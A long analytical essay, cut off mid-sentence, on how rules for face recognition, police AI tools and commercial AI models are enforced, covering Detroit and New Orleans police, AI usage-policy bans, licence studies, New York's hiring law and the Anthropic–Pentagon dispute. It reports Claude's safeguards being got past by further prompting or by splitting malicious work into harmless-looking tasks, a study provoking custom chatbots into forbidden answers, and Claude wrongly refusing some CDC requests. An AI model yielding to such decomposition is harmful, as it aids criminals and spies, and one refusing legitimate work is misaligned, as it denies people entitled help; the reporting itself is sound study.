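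Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail because of a face recognition match whose origin is still unclear. Someone had impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The bank told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her.

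Officers in those two counties may not have known that they needed to corroborate a software match. This doesn't excuse the investigation, because they could still have asked who had recognised her and checked where she was at the time. But a rule about face recognition works only if the officer who receives a suspect's name also receives the warning that the match needs corroboration.

### When the extra evidence isn't independent

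Wessler objects to the standard rule because a line-up built around a match can repeat the software's mistake. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that involved such line-ups. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that police may effectively trick a witness this way.

We can calculate how much a witness's choice should change a detective's mind:

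odds after the line-up = odds before × (chance of picking the suspect if guilty ÷ chance of picking the suspect if innocent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If police found the suspect through a tip about a car, an innocent suspect might not look much like the culprit, and the witness would pick that person only 10% of the time. An identification would then raise the chance of guilt to 77%. But if the software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 60% of the time, and an identification would raise the chance of guilt only to 36%.

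Evidence that has nothing to do with faces avoids this problem. If 90% of guilty suspects but only 5% of innocent ones had their phones near the crime scene, finding that a suspect's phone was there would raise the chance of guilt from 30% to 89%. A useful rule should specify what kind of evidence counts, because two pieces of evidence can share the same error.

Officers can be influenced in the same way as witnesses. Fingerprint examiners in a 2012 study were more likely to declare a false match when a computer put the print at the top of its list. In Detroit's case against Robert Williams, a trained state examiner chose his photograph from hundreds of candidates. She later described in detail how the facial hair and lips matched the thief's, but Williams was innocent. Detectives who "confirm" a match by looking at the two photographs make the same comparison with less training.

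Police and vendors reply that the technology solves crimes and that the rule works when officers follow it. Federal investigators used face recognition to help identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, but they also gathered phone locations and social media posts. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but nobody has independently tested its accuracy with the poor images police often use. A captain in Montgomery County, Maryland, told reporters that his department doesn't treat face recognition like DNA or fingerprints and doesn't make arrests based solely on it. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, which represents vendors, praised Maryland's law as the most comprehensive in the country. Before that law existed, Montgomery County was one of the places that sought Williams, the Oklahoma grandmother.

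Some officials don't accept that officers always need more evidence. The Post found four cases in Florence, Kentucky, in which police had arrested people without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said officers should be allowed to use "common sense and available methods". The defendant in one of the four cases pleaded guilty, so police can break the rule and still arrest the right person.

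A federal judge has since taken a stricter view in another Florence case. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated AI match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He has so far refused the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing.

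A line-up may still be enough to protect an officer in court. In 2025 another judge dismissed a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had picked her photo from a line-up. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge said Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal. If courts keep ruling this way, officers will have a legal reason to follow a facial recognition match with a line-up, but little reason to check whether the line-up adds any evidence.

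### Detroit's two sets of rules

Detroit police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. In 2019 the civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved one. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, the policy let police search only for suspects in violent crimes or home invasions. An analyst had to verify any match, a supervisor had to approve it, and police could not arrest someone based on the match alone. The board received weekly reports, and officers could lose their jobs for misconduct.

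The department wrongfully arrested at least three people after false matches. It arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, before the policy took effect that September, and arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and Woodruff in February 2023, after it took effect. The policy allowed police to follow up a match with steps that added almost no information. In Williams's case, they showed a line-up to a store employee who hadn't witnessed the theft. After Woodruff's arrest became public, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that moving straight from a match to a line-up could taint the result.

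Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and tighten its rules. After a face recognition lead, police now need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they can put that person in a line-up. They also can't seek an arrest warrant based only on a match followed by a line-up. The settlement required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police had used the software to get a warrant.

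This rule is better than the one from 2019 because it bans a specific shortcut. A supervisor can check the file to see whether officers found independent evidence before they held the line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

| Year | Face recognition searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The figures for 2021 and 2023 come from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and the others from BridgeDetroit. Searches probably began to fall before the new rules, though the department credits the rules for the drop. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 50 searches in the first half of 2024, before the settlement, but they ran only 28 in the whole year. The publicity and lawsuit after Woodruff's arrest may have made detectives cautious before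 the policy changed.

Police now run fewer face recognition searches, so they have fewer chances to break the rules. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, so if the department reported every search, police had at most one chance that year to break the line-up rule with a new lead. In 2020, about 60% of 115 searches produced a possible match, which gave them about 69 chances. The risk has fallen a great deal, but these numbers don't show how carefully detectives now handle a lead. The department says it has no data on how often face recognition has led to an arrest. It completed the audit of old cases but didn't immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

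Police could also have moved their searches to another agency. Detroit hasn't paid for its own software since 2022, but it has an agreement with the Michigan State Police, who run searches for local departments. Detroit police say their reports to the board include these searches. To check this, BridgeDetroit asked the state police how many requests Detroit had made, and was billed $1,000. It narrowed its request and was still waiting for the records when it published its article.

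Police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly got around local bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them, according to the Post's summary of its work in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. No similar evidence has emerged against Detroit, but comparing the state's request records with the department's reports could show whether its police have done the same.

We also don't know whether the stricter rules have hurt investigations. Detroit detectives lost little if the 91 searches a year they gave up would mostly have produced false leads, but they lost a lot if some of those searches would have led them to a murderer they never caught. Nobody has published clearance rates for comparable cases before and after the change, so we can't tell from the fall in searches whether the city is safer.

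### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 but lifted part of the ban in 2022. The new ordinance let police use the software to search for particular suspects in violent crimes, but not for general surveillance. Officers had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state centre, and the department had to report its searches to the city council.

From early 2023, officers also got matches from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit that ran a network of more than 200 cameras with face recognition. Its software compared people on the street with a watch list and sent an alert to officers' phones when it found a match. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025. By the nonprofit's count, the alerts played a role in at least 34 arrests, but the department left them out of its reports to the council.

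Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had told Project NOLA in April to turn off the automatic alerts until she was sure that officers' use of them complied with the law. By then the alerts had been running for about two years, and reporters were already asking questions.

The council had written a fairly clear rule and required regular reports, but it relied on the police to disclose their own searches. An outside organisation owned the cameras and ran the software, which may have made it easier for officers to think the ordinance didn't apply. Live alerts also leave less time for the standard safeguard of looking for other evidence. A detective with a still image can spend a week on that, while an officer whose phone shows that a wanted man is two streets away will want to stop him before he leaves.

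To prevent this, a council could ban officers from acting on matches from anyone except the state centre and require arrest reports to give the source of every identification. Auditors could then compare a sample of arrests with the alerts on the nonprofit's system, without waiting for the police to report a violation.

### Licence-plate searches

Licence-plate readers are roadside cameras that record passing cars. Flock Safety, a large American supplier, lets police forces share their cameras, so an officer in Texas can search for a car in Illinois. The officer has to enter a reason for the search, which Flock records in a log that the cameras' owners can inspect. The public can sometimes get the log through public records requests.

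In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used these logs to show that local police had run thousands of searches that appeared to concern immigration, some of them for federal agents. That month an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman. The recorded reason was that she'd had an abortion, but the sheriff said his office was worried about her safety. The search included cameras in Illinois, where state law forbids police from sharing plate data for abortion or immigration enforcement.

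After Illinois officials investigated, Flock cut off some outside agencies' access to the state's cameras. It also created a filter that blocks a search if the stated reason contains a forbidden term, such as "abortion" or "immigration". Flock could add this limit to cameras already in use.

But the filter can check only what the officer types. It gives a useful warning to officers who don't know the law, while those who want to evade it can enter "investigation" and search anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers run 1,000 forbidden searches a month and give the real reason for 600 of them. Once the filter is in place, the log will show no forbidden reasons, whether officers have given up all 600 searches or have given up 100 and relabelled the other 500. Auditors will also have lost the words that helped them find violations.

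Auditors could look for relabelling as Fyfe did with New York's accidental shots. They could check whether vague reasons became more common after the filter was introduced, particularly among officers who used to enter forbidden ones. They could also require a case number and compare a random sample of searches with the case files. That takes more work than a list of banned words, but to fool the auditors an officer would need to invent a case rather than just a reason.

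### Reports written with AI

Supervisors, prosecutors and courts rely on officers' written reports to judge whether police followed every other rule. During the Chicago litigation over federal agents' use of force, a body camera recorded an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report narrative from one brief sentence about an encounter and several images. Ellis (2025) wrote in a footnote to *Opinion and Order* that if agents used ChatGPT for their force reports, this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". She didn't say whether the agent had filed the text, and she cited only one instance, so we can't tell how common the practice was.

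An agent can leave his reason for firing tear gas out of a one-sentence prompt, and a language model may supply a plausible one. The agent might not notice, or might prefer the new version. An Associated Press story about the footnote (Minnesota Lawyer, 2025) reported that agencies lack clear policies on using AI for these reports.

Axon, the Taser's maker, sells Draft One, a product designed to draft police reports from the audio of an officer's body camera. This gives it more to work from than a single sentence. The officer must fill in missing details and confirm that the report is accurate. Police forces can also turn on a safeguard, optional like the Taser's five-second limit, that inserts obvious errors the officer must remove before submitting the report.

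Little public evidence shows how many forces switch this safeguard on. Where they do, it tests only whether officers have skimmed the draft. An officer could delete an absurd sentence about a talking frog and still miss that the software had attributed a threat to the wrong person. A supervisor could check more thoroughly by comparing a sample of finished reports with the video.

It would also help to know what the software wrote and what the officer changed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One didn't keep the original draft. A court might therefore have no way to check an officer's claim that the software was to blame for a false statement. California passed a law that October requiring police to disclose their use of AI in reports and keep the first draft. A defence lawyer there should be able to compare the two versions if the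 officer used an approved tool and disclosed it. An agent who pastes text from ChatGPT on a personal phone may leave no draft for the department to keep.

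## Can AI suppliers and regulators enforce rules on ordinary customers?

AI suppliers have far more control over ordinary customers than a weapon maker has over a police force, because they can refuse requests, monitor conversations and close accounts. They use these powers heavily. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. But suppliers mainly enforce rules about what people type. They seldom learn whether customers follow rules about how to use the output, such as having a doctor check a diagnosis, and with open-weight models they learn almost nothing. Regulators could fill part of this gap, but New York City has barely enforced its law on hiring algorithms, and the European Union has postponed its requirement that customers follow suppliers' instructions.

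### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI used to check what its business customers planned to build. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), developers had to submit their applications and wait for approval until October 2022. On 9 November the company stopped requiring them to register and said it would monitor for violations instead. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, and reviewing every use in advance would soon have been impractical. OpenAI still requires prior approval for a few kinds of customer, including services that give others direct access to its models.

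Everyone else agrees to the policy as part of the contract. The supplier also trains the model to refuse some requests, but these refusals don't match the policy exactly. Klyman distinguishes rules for users from rules for the model's own behaviour, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* notes that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. Some customers doing legitimate security or biology research can apply for looser safeguards.

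Software then looks for violations that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists methods that include blocklists, software that classifies text, and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. The software can also look for patterns across conversations. When it flags something, trained staff read the surrounding messages, because the software may miss what the user intended.

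Suppose a hypothetical supplier receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them break its policy. If its software catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests, it will flag 950 violations and 9,990 innocent requests. Fewer than one flag in ten will be correct. If the supplier banned people based on flags alone, it would mostly punish innocent people. Having staff read all 10,940 flagged conversations would require many employees and intrude on many people's privacy.

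The penalties increase in steps. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a warning, then a temporary suspension, then a ban in severe cases. Anthropic may also slow down or limit a customer's access. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict a repeat violator's whole Google account, which could harm that person much more than losing access to a chatbot. OpenAI contacts the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible danger to someone else.

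### A test of automated screening

Suppliers don't usually publish how accurate their screening is. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) provides some evidence from the case of a company screening its own staff's requests before passing them to an AI system. Cisneros-Velarde wrote nine rules, such as a ban on asking for session cookies (small files that keep a user logged in), and gathered 25 requests for each. About 53% of the 225 requests were acceptable. He then asked six open-weight models to identify which requests broke a rule, and which one.

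The best result was 55% correct. A screener that approved everything would have scored about 53%, and one of the smallest models matched that by approving nearly everything. The best model caught many violations, but it also wrongly flagged almost half the acceptable requests.

The test was meant to be hard. Many acceptable requests contained words from the rules, and a model had to name the right rule to get credit for catching a violation. The models were also much weaker than the ones leading suppliers can use, and nobody had trained them for the task. We therefore can't infer from the results how often OpenAI or Google misjudges a request. But the results do suggest that a company can't police its staff just by giving a small model a list of rules.

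### Rules about what happens next

Some of the most important rules concern what a customer does with the model's answer. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment, credit and medicine "without human review". Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendations in such areas before anyone relies on them, and that person must have the authority to change them. Its customers must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. An earlier version of Anthropic's rule applied only when the output reached consumers, but the current one also covers an employer who uses the model to rank job applicants. Customers may skip the review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person affected, such as paying an insurance claim in full.

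Neither company can easily check whether the review takes place. An employer's software sends a CV to the supplier's computers and receives a score. The supplier sees the same exchange whether a recruiter then spends ten minutes on the application or rejects everyone below a certain score without reading further. A supplier could ask customers for records of their reviews or audit a sample of them, but neither policy describes such routine checks.

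Anthropic has different rules for machines that could injure people, such as vehicles, factory presses and devices that deliver drugs. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine, and it must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to the model. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must also enforce any limits on speed, force or dose. Like the Taser's five-second cut-off, such a limit works even when the operator isn't paying attention, and it also works when the model sends a dangerous command. But Anthropic still relies on the customer to install it.

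Bans should also deter businesses more than casual users, because a company that has built its product on a model could lose the product, while someone with a free account can often open another one. But businesses can break the human-review rule with little risk that the supplier will notice.

### What the misuse reports add

Suppliers now publish accounts of the worst misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, many involving spies and organised criminals. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common misuse is, but they are more useful as evidence of where the safeguards fail.

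The models' refusals were inconsistent. In one case Claude refused to write a report on people whom Chinese security officials wanted to suppress, but it produced similar guidance after further prompting. In another case it complied over many sessions. It refused most openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards were less reliable when the user split the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless. A safeguard that checks each request separately will struggle to catch this, because a fraudster's web page may contain the same code as a bakery's.

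Intent can be unclear even to a person who reads everything. Jacob Klein, who leads the team behind the report, called the possible biological weapons cases "incredibly nuanced", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The users were working scientists, and Anthropic didn't claim they meant any harm.

A supplier may also misjudge who is using an account. For about three weeks, attackers used an AI access key stolen from one of their victims. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who hid their location to get around the company's block on users in China. Banning such users may only send them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that people who misuse AI sometimes use several models for different parts of the work. Suppliers can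 partly make up for this by sharing what they know. Anthropic found a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's investigations of hacked organisations as well as on activity in its Gemini models, so it may find attacks that used another supplier's AI.

Some bans come too late to undo the harm. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the design work, but the finished system ran on the customer's own computers with a different model.

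### Eleven million bans

Anthropic's count of bans has grown very quickly.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

In between, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The 16-fold rise in bans doesn't mean that customers became 16 times worse at following the usage policy, because Anthropic also gained users and may have become better at finding violations. The 2026 total also includes bans for breaking other terms, such as the rules on which countries may use Claude, while Anthropic (2025) mentioned only the usage policy when describing the earlier enforcement.

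One person or company can also hold many accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of sending it almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, to help train a rival model. The total number of bans can therefore include thousands for one violator and none for a hospital that skips human review for a year.

Anthropic could estimate a compliance rate by having staff review a random sample of conversations, including those the software didn't flag. The review still wouldn't show what customers did with the answers.

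Appeals provide limited evidence of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. People appealed about 3.5% of the bans in early 2026, and Anthropic overturned 11% of those, up from 3% a year earlier. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong at the same rate, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. The true figure is probably much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some innocent users may have switched to a competitor instead of appealing.

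### Open-source projects that break the terms

Researchers can look for violations outside the supplier's own records. In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) examined software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They started with 16 subjects they considered risky under the EU's AI Act, such as healthcare, finance and autonomous driving, and found 12,523 projects written mainly in Python. They kept the 173 that used a popular library for running AI models, then read the code to see what the models did.

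In 45 of these projects, a model made or recommended decisions. The researchers compared each project with the terms of the models it used and found potential violations in 25, or 56%. Fourteen of these used OpenAI's GPT models, whose terms forbade automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Others used Google's Gemini for medical or financial advice, although Google told users not to rely on it for that.

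Most of the 45 projects checked the model's output in some way. For example, a medical program might reject a combination of incompatible drugs, and a trading program might limit how much it invests in one stock. Such checks can prevent serious mistakes, but they don't satisfy a rule that requires a human reviewer.

The 56% figure comes from projects where violations were most likely, so it doesn't show that most AI customers break the rules. The researchers deliberately chose risky subjects, and then projects in which the model affected decisions. The 25 projects with violations make up 14% of all 173, though the researchers didn't check the terms for 128 of the 173. Their method would also have missed projects that reached a commercial model without using that library.

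The code also doesn't show how a program was used. A student may have written a trading program that never bought a share, and a clinic that installs a diagnostic program may have a doctor check every result. Twenty of the 45 projects produced recommendations, which the researchers counted as decisions because recommendations can have serious consequences. Some of the terms are also vague. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids the unlicensed practice of a profession, but it's hard to tell from a program whether its user will have a professional licence. Arshid and colleagues therefore call these violations "potential".

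They write that all the potential violations involved proprietary models, but their figures include projects using open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which anyone can download. At most 19 of the 25 projects could have broken the terms of GPT or Gemini, so at least six broke only the terms of open-weight models, and no supplier could have switched those six off.

### Custom chatbots and employees

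OpenAI lets customers give ChatGPT their own instructions and publish the result as a "custom GPT" in an online store. In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), David Rodriguez and colleagues tested 782 custom GPTs with an automated system. It wrote prompts intended to provoke answers that OpenAI's policies forbid, sent them to each chatbot, and used another language model to judge the replies. About 59% of the chatbots gave at least some sign of breaking the policies.

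The researchers chose three categories where they could expect problems: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. They also measured how chatbots behaved when provoked, not what customers had asked them to do. Much of the bad behaviour came from OpenAI's underlying model rather than the instructions customers had added. Blaming the customer in those cases would be unfair, because OpenAI's own safeguards had failed to block the answers. OpenAI had also allowed the chatbots into its store, where it could have tested them itself.

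The operator in an ordinary company is usually an employee, who must also follow the employer's rules. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, published in 2025. Almost half the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into a public chatbot. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

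These answers could be too low, because people may not want to confess or may not know their employer's policy. They also measure the share of people who break the rules, while a compliance rate measures the share of uses that follow them. Suppose half of a company's employees each break the rules once in every 100 uses, and the other half never do. A survey would find that 50% of employees had broken the rules, but 99.5% of uses would have followed them. Even that compliance rate would allow serious harm if the one use in 200 that broke the rules sent a customer database to a stranger.

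An employer can do more than an AI supplier to prevent unauthorized use of AI at work. A supplier that receives a pasted contract doesn't know whether the employee had permission to share it. The employer can block public chatbots on work computers and provide an approved one, although employees can still use their phones. Employees who hide their use of AI keep their managers from learning which rules people find unworkable.

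### Open-weight licences

Before releasing an open-weight model, the supplier can train it to refuse some requests and attach a licence that forbids certain uses. After release, the supplier doesn't receive users' requests, so it can't screen them, and it has no user accounts to close. People can also retrain the model, which may weaken its refusals.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only about 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for, and 12.1%, or roughly 79,000 models, had a licence that restricts use. These models make up less than 5% of all those on the site. But some, including Llama and Gemma, are very widely used, so restricted licences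 may cover a much larger share of actual use.

Demand for such licences seems real. In 14 months, people created more than 300 with the researchers' online tool, despite little advertising. Users could add optional restrictions to ten compulsory ones. They often chose clauses against disinformation but seldom chose those against causing injury or death, perhaps because a program that writes text seemed unlikely to cause either.

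It is harder to find out whether customers obey the rules. Existing tools can scan a company's code for a licensed model, but they usually can't detect how the company uses it. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public system for reporting violations, along with fingerprints for models and hidden marks in their output to help trace them. A mark could show which model wrote a fraudulent letter, but the supplier would still need to find the person who sent it.

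Even then, the supplier would have to sue. Klyman wrote in 2024 that nobody had tested the use restrictions in these licences in court, and that few people are paid to enforce them. He thought the licences could still discourage some misuse, because most companies aren't trying to do harm and may follow a clear rule. This is plausible for a large company whose lawyers read licences before it adopts a model, but less so for an individual who downloads a model in a few minutes.

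The restriction can also disappear as people pass a model on. Programmers often retrain a published model, publish the new version, and build it into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), James Jewitt and colleagues traced licences through such chains. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developers dropped the restrictive terms and released the application under a permissive licence.

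The chance that a restriction survives several steps can fall quickly:

chance that the rule reaches the user = (chance that it survives one step)ⁿ, where n is the number of steps

If a restriction had a 65% chance of surviving each step, about 42% of restrictions would survive two steps and 27% would survive three. This is only an illustration, because Jewitt and colleagues' figure covers only the last kind of step, and developers who drop a restriction once may be more likely to do it again. Unlike a shooter who ignores the instructions on a box of ammunition, a user at the end of such a chain may break the original supplier's rule without ever having seen it, because the terms they received were wrong.

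Sites that host models could automatically copy restrictions from one version to the next and warn developers who choose an incompatible licence. That would reduce honest mistakes but wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to break the restrictions, so a supplier that considers a use too dangerous to allow has to decide whether to publish the model at all.

### New York's hiring law

A regulator can demand records from the customer without relying on the supplier's contract. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. Employers who use it must get an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates in advance.

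The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If the software recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios, but doesn't require them to reach any particular ratio.

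Few employers seem to have posted audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to theirs, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so an employer can avoid the law if the software's score is only one factor among several and doesn't outweigh the others. A manager who looks briefly at each application may therefore give the employer a reason not to publish an audit, even if the manager nearly always follows the software. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an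 outsider can't tell which employers have a valid reason for not publishing.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. Publishing a low ratio could give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation of Local Law 144 is at most $500. Fines can rise to $1,500 for later violations and accumulate daily, so a determined regulator could make violations expensive.

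The city's regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, wasn't very determined. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about making a complaint, operators misdirected about three-quarters of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

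The small number of complaints is unsurprising because rejected applicants usually don't know whether software scored their applications. An employer that breaks the law by not giving notice also hides the violation from the person most likely to report it. To enforce such a law, the department would have to choose employers to investigate without waiting for complaints, ask what software they use, and check their answers against purchase records. A law could also require software suppliers to list their customers in the city, which would give the department a count of employers to start from.

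### Europe's duty to follow the instructions

The EU's AI Act goes further by giving some of the supplier's instructions the force of law. Under Article 26, an organisation that deploys a high-risk AI system must take suitable measures to use it according to its instructions. The organisation must also monitor how the system works, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. Breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

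High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these uses. It will apply from August 2028 to high-risk AI built into machinery and other products that already have their own safety laws. There is no evidence yet of how well the duty works.

A regulator could help with the rules that suppliers find hardest to enforce. A supplier can't tell whether a bank's staff really review the model's loan decisions, but a regulator could ask for the logs and the names of the reviewers. If one employee approved 900 recommendations in an hour, the review was probably worthless. The regulator could also compare a sample of decisions with the model's recommendations to see how often reviewers disagreed.

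However, how well the duty works depends on the quality of the instructions. A supplier may write more warnings than any customer can follow, as the Taser's maker arguably did. An instruction to "ensure appropriate human oversight" is also much harder to enforce than one to have a named person record a reason for every rejected application.

A customer can turn a general-purpose model into a hiring tool by asking it to rank CVs. If a customer changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the Act treats that customer as the supplier of a new system, with much heavier duties that include testing and documentation. A small business that pastes applications into a chatbot may not realise that it has become a supplier. The regulator may not know either, unless it inspects the business or a rejected applicant finds out.

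## Can a supplier hold a government to its usage policy?

A supplier can refuse to sell to a government that rejects its usage policy, but it has little power to make the government follow the policy after the sale. Anthropic kept two restrictions in its terms for the American military but couldn't see whether the military obeyed them. When Anthropic refused to remove them in February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk, and by September had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to competitors. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025, but only after journalists had exposed the unit's mass surveillance, and by then the unit had reportedly moved its data.

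### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for them to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accessed Claude on its classified systems through Palantir, a data analytics company. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), competitors' models weren't yet in use on those systems when the dispute began.

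In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a portal for its staff, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations that followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law hadn't anticipated. For example, a model might be able to study the movements of a million people one by one, which no team of analysts could do.

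In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit any lawful use. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

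Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The government had never before applied the designation to an American company, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in an earlier ruling.

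Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. He relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. In it, Michael called the company's conduct an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but the two sides never reached a deal.

### The Pentagon's case

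The Pentagon's broadest argument is that a supplier shouldn't overrule officials who answer to voters. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

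Michael gave practical reasons too. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. A commander facing a swarm of drones might not have time to call. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said this made him doubt that the company would let its software keep working.

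The Pentagon also needs new versions of a model to keep up with the technology, and Anthropic decides how to train them. It could train the next version to refuse certain military tasks, and officials might not discover this until a mission depended on it. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude unexpectedly refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

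### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic said it couldn't shut Claude down during an operation. It gives the Pentagon or a contractor a finished model, and can't then alter it, switch it off or read the prompts. The military version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. Michael first warned that the company might cut off access mid-operation. The government's lawyers later said that real-time access wasn't the Pentagon's "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

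That risk depends on two chances:

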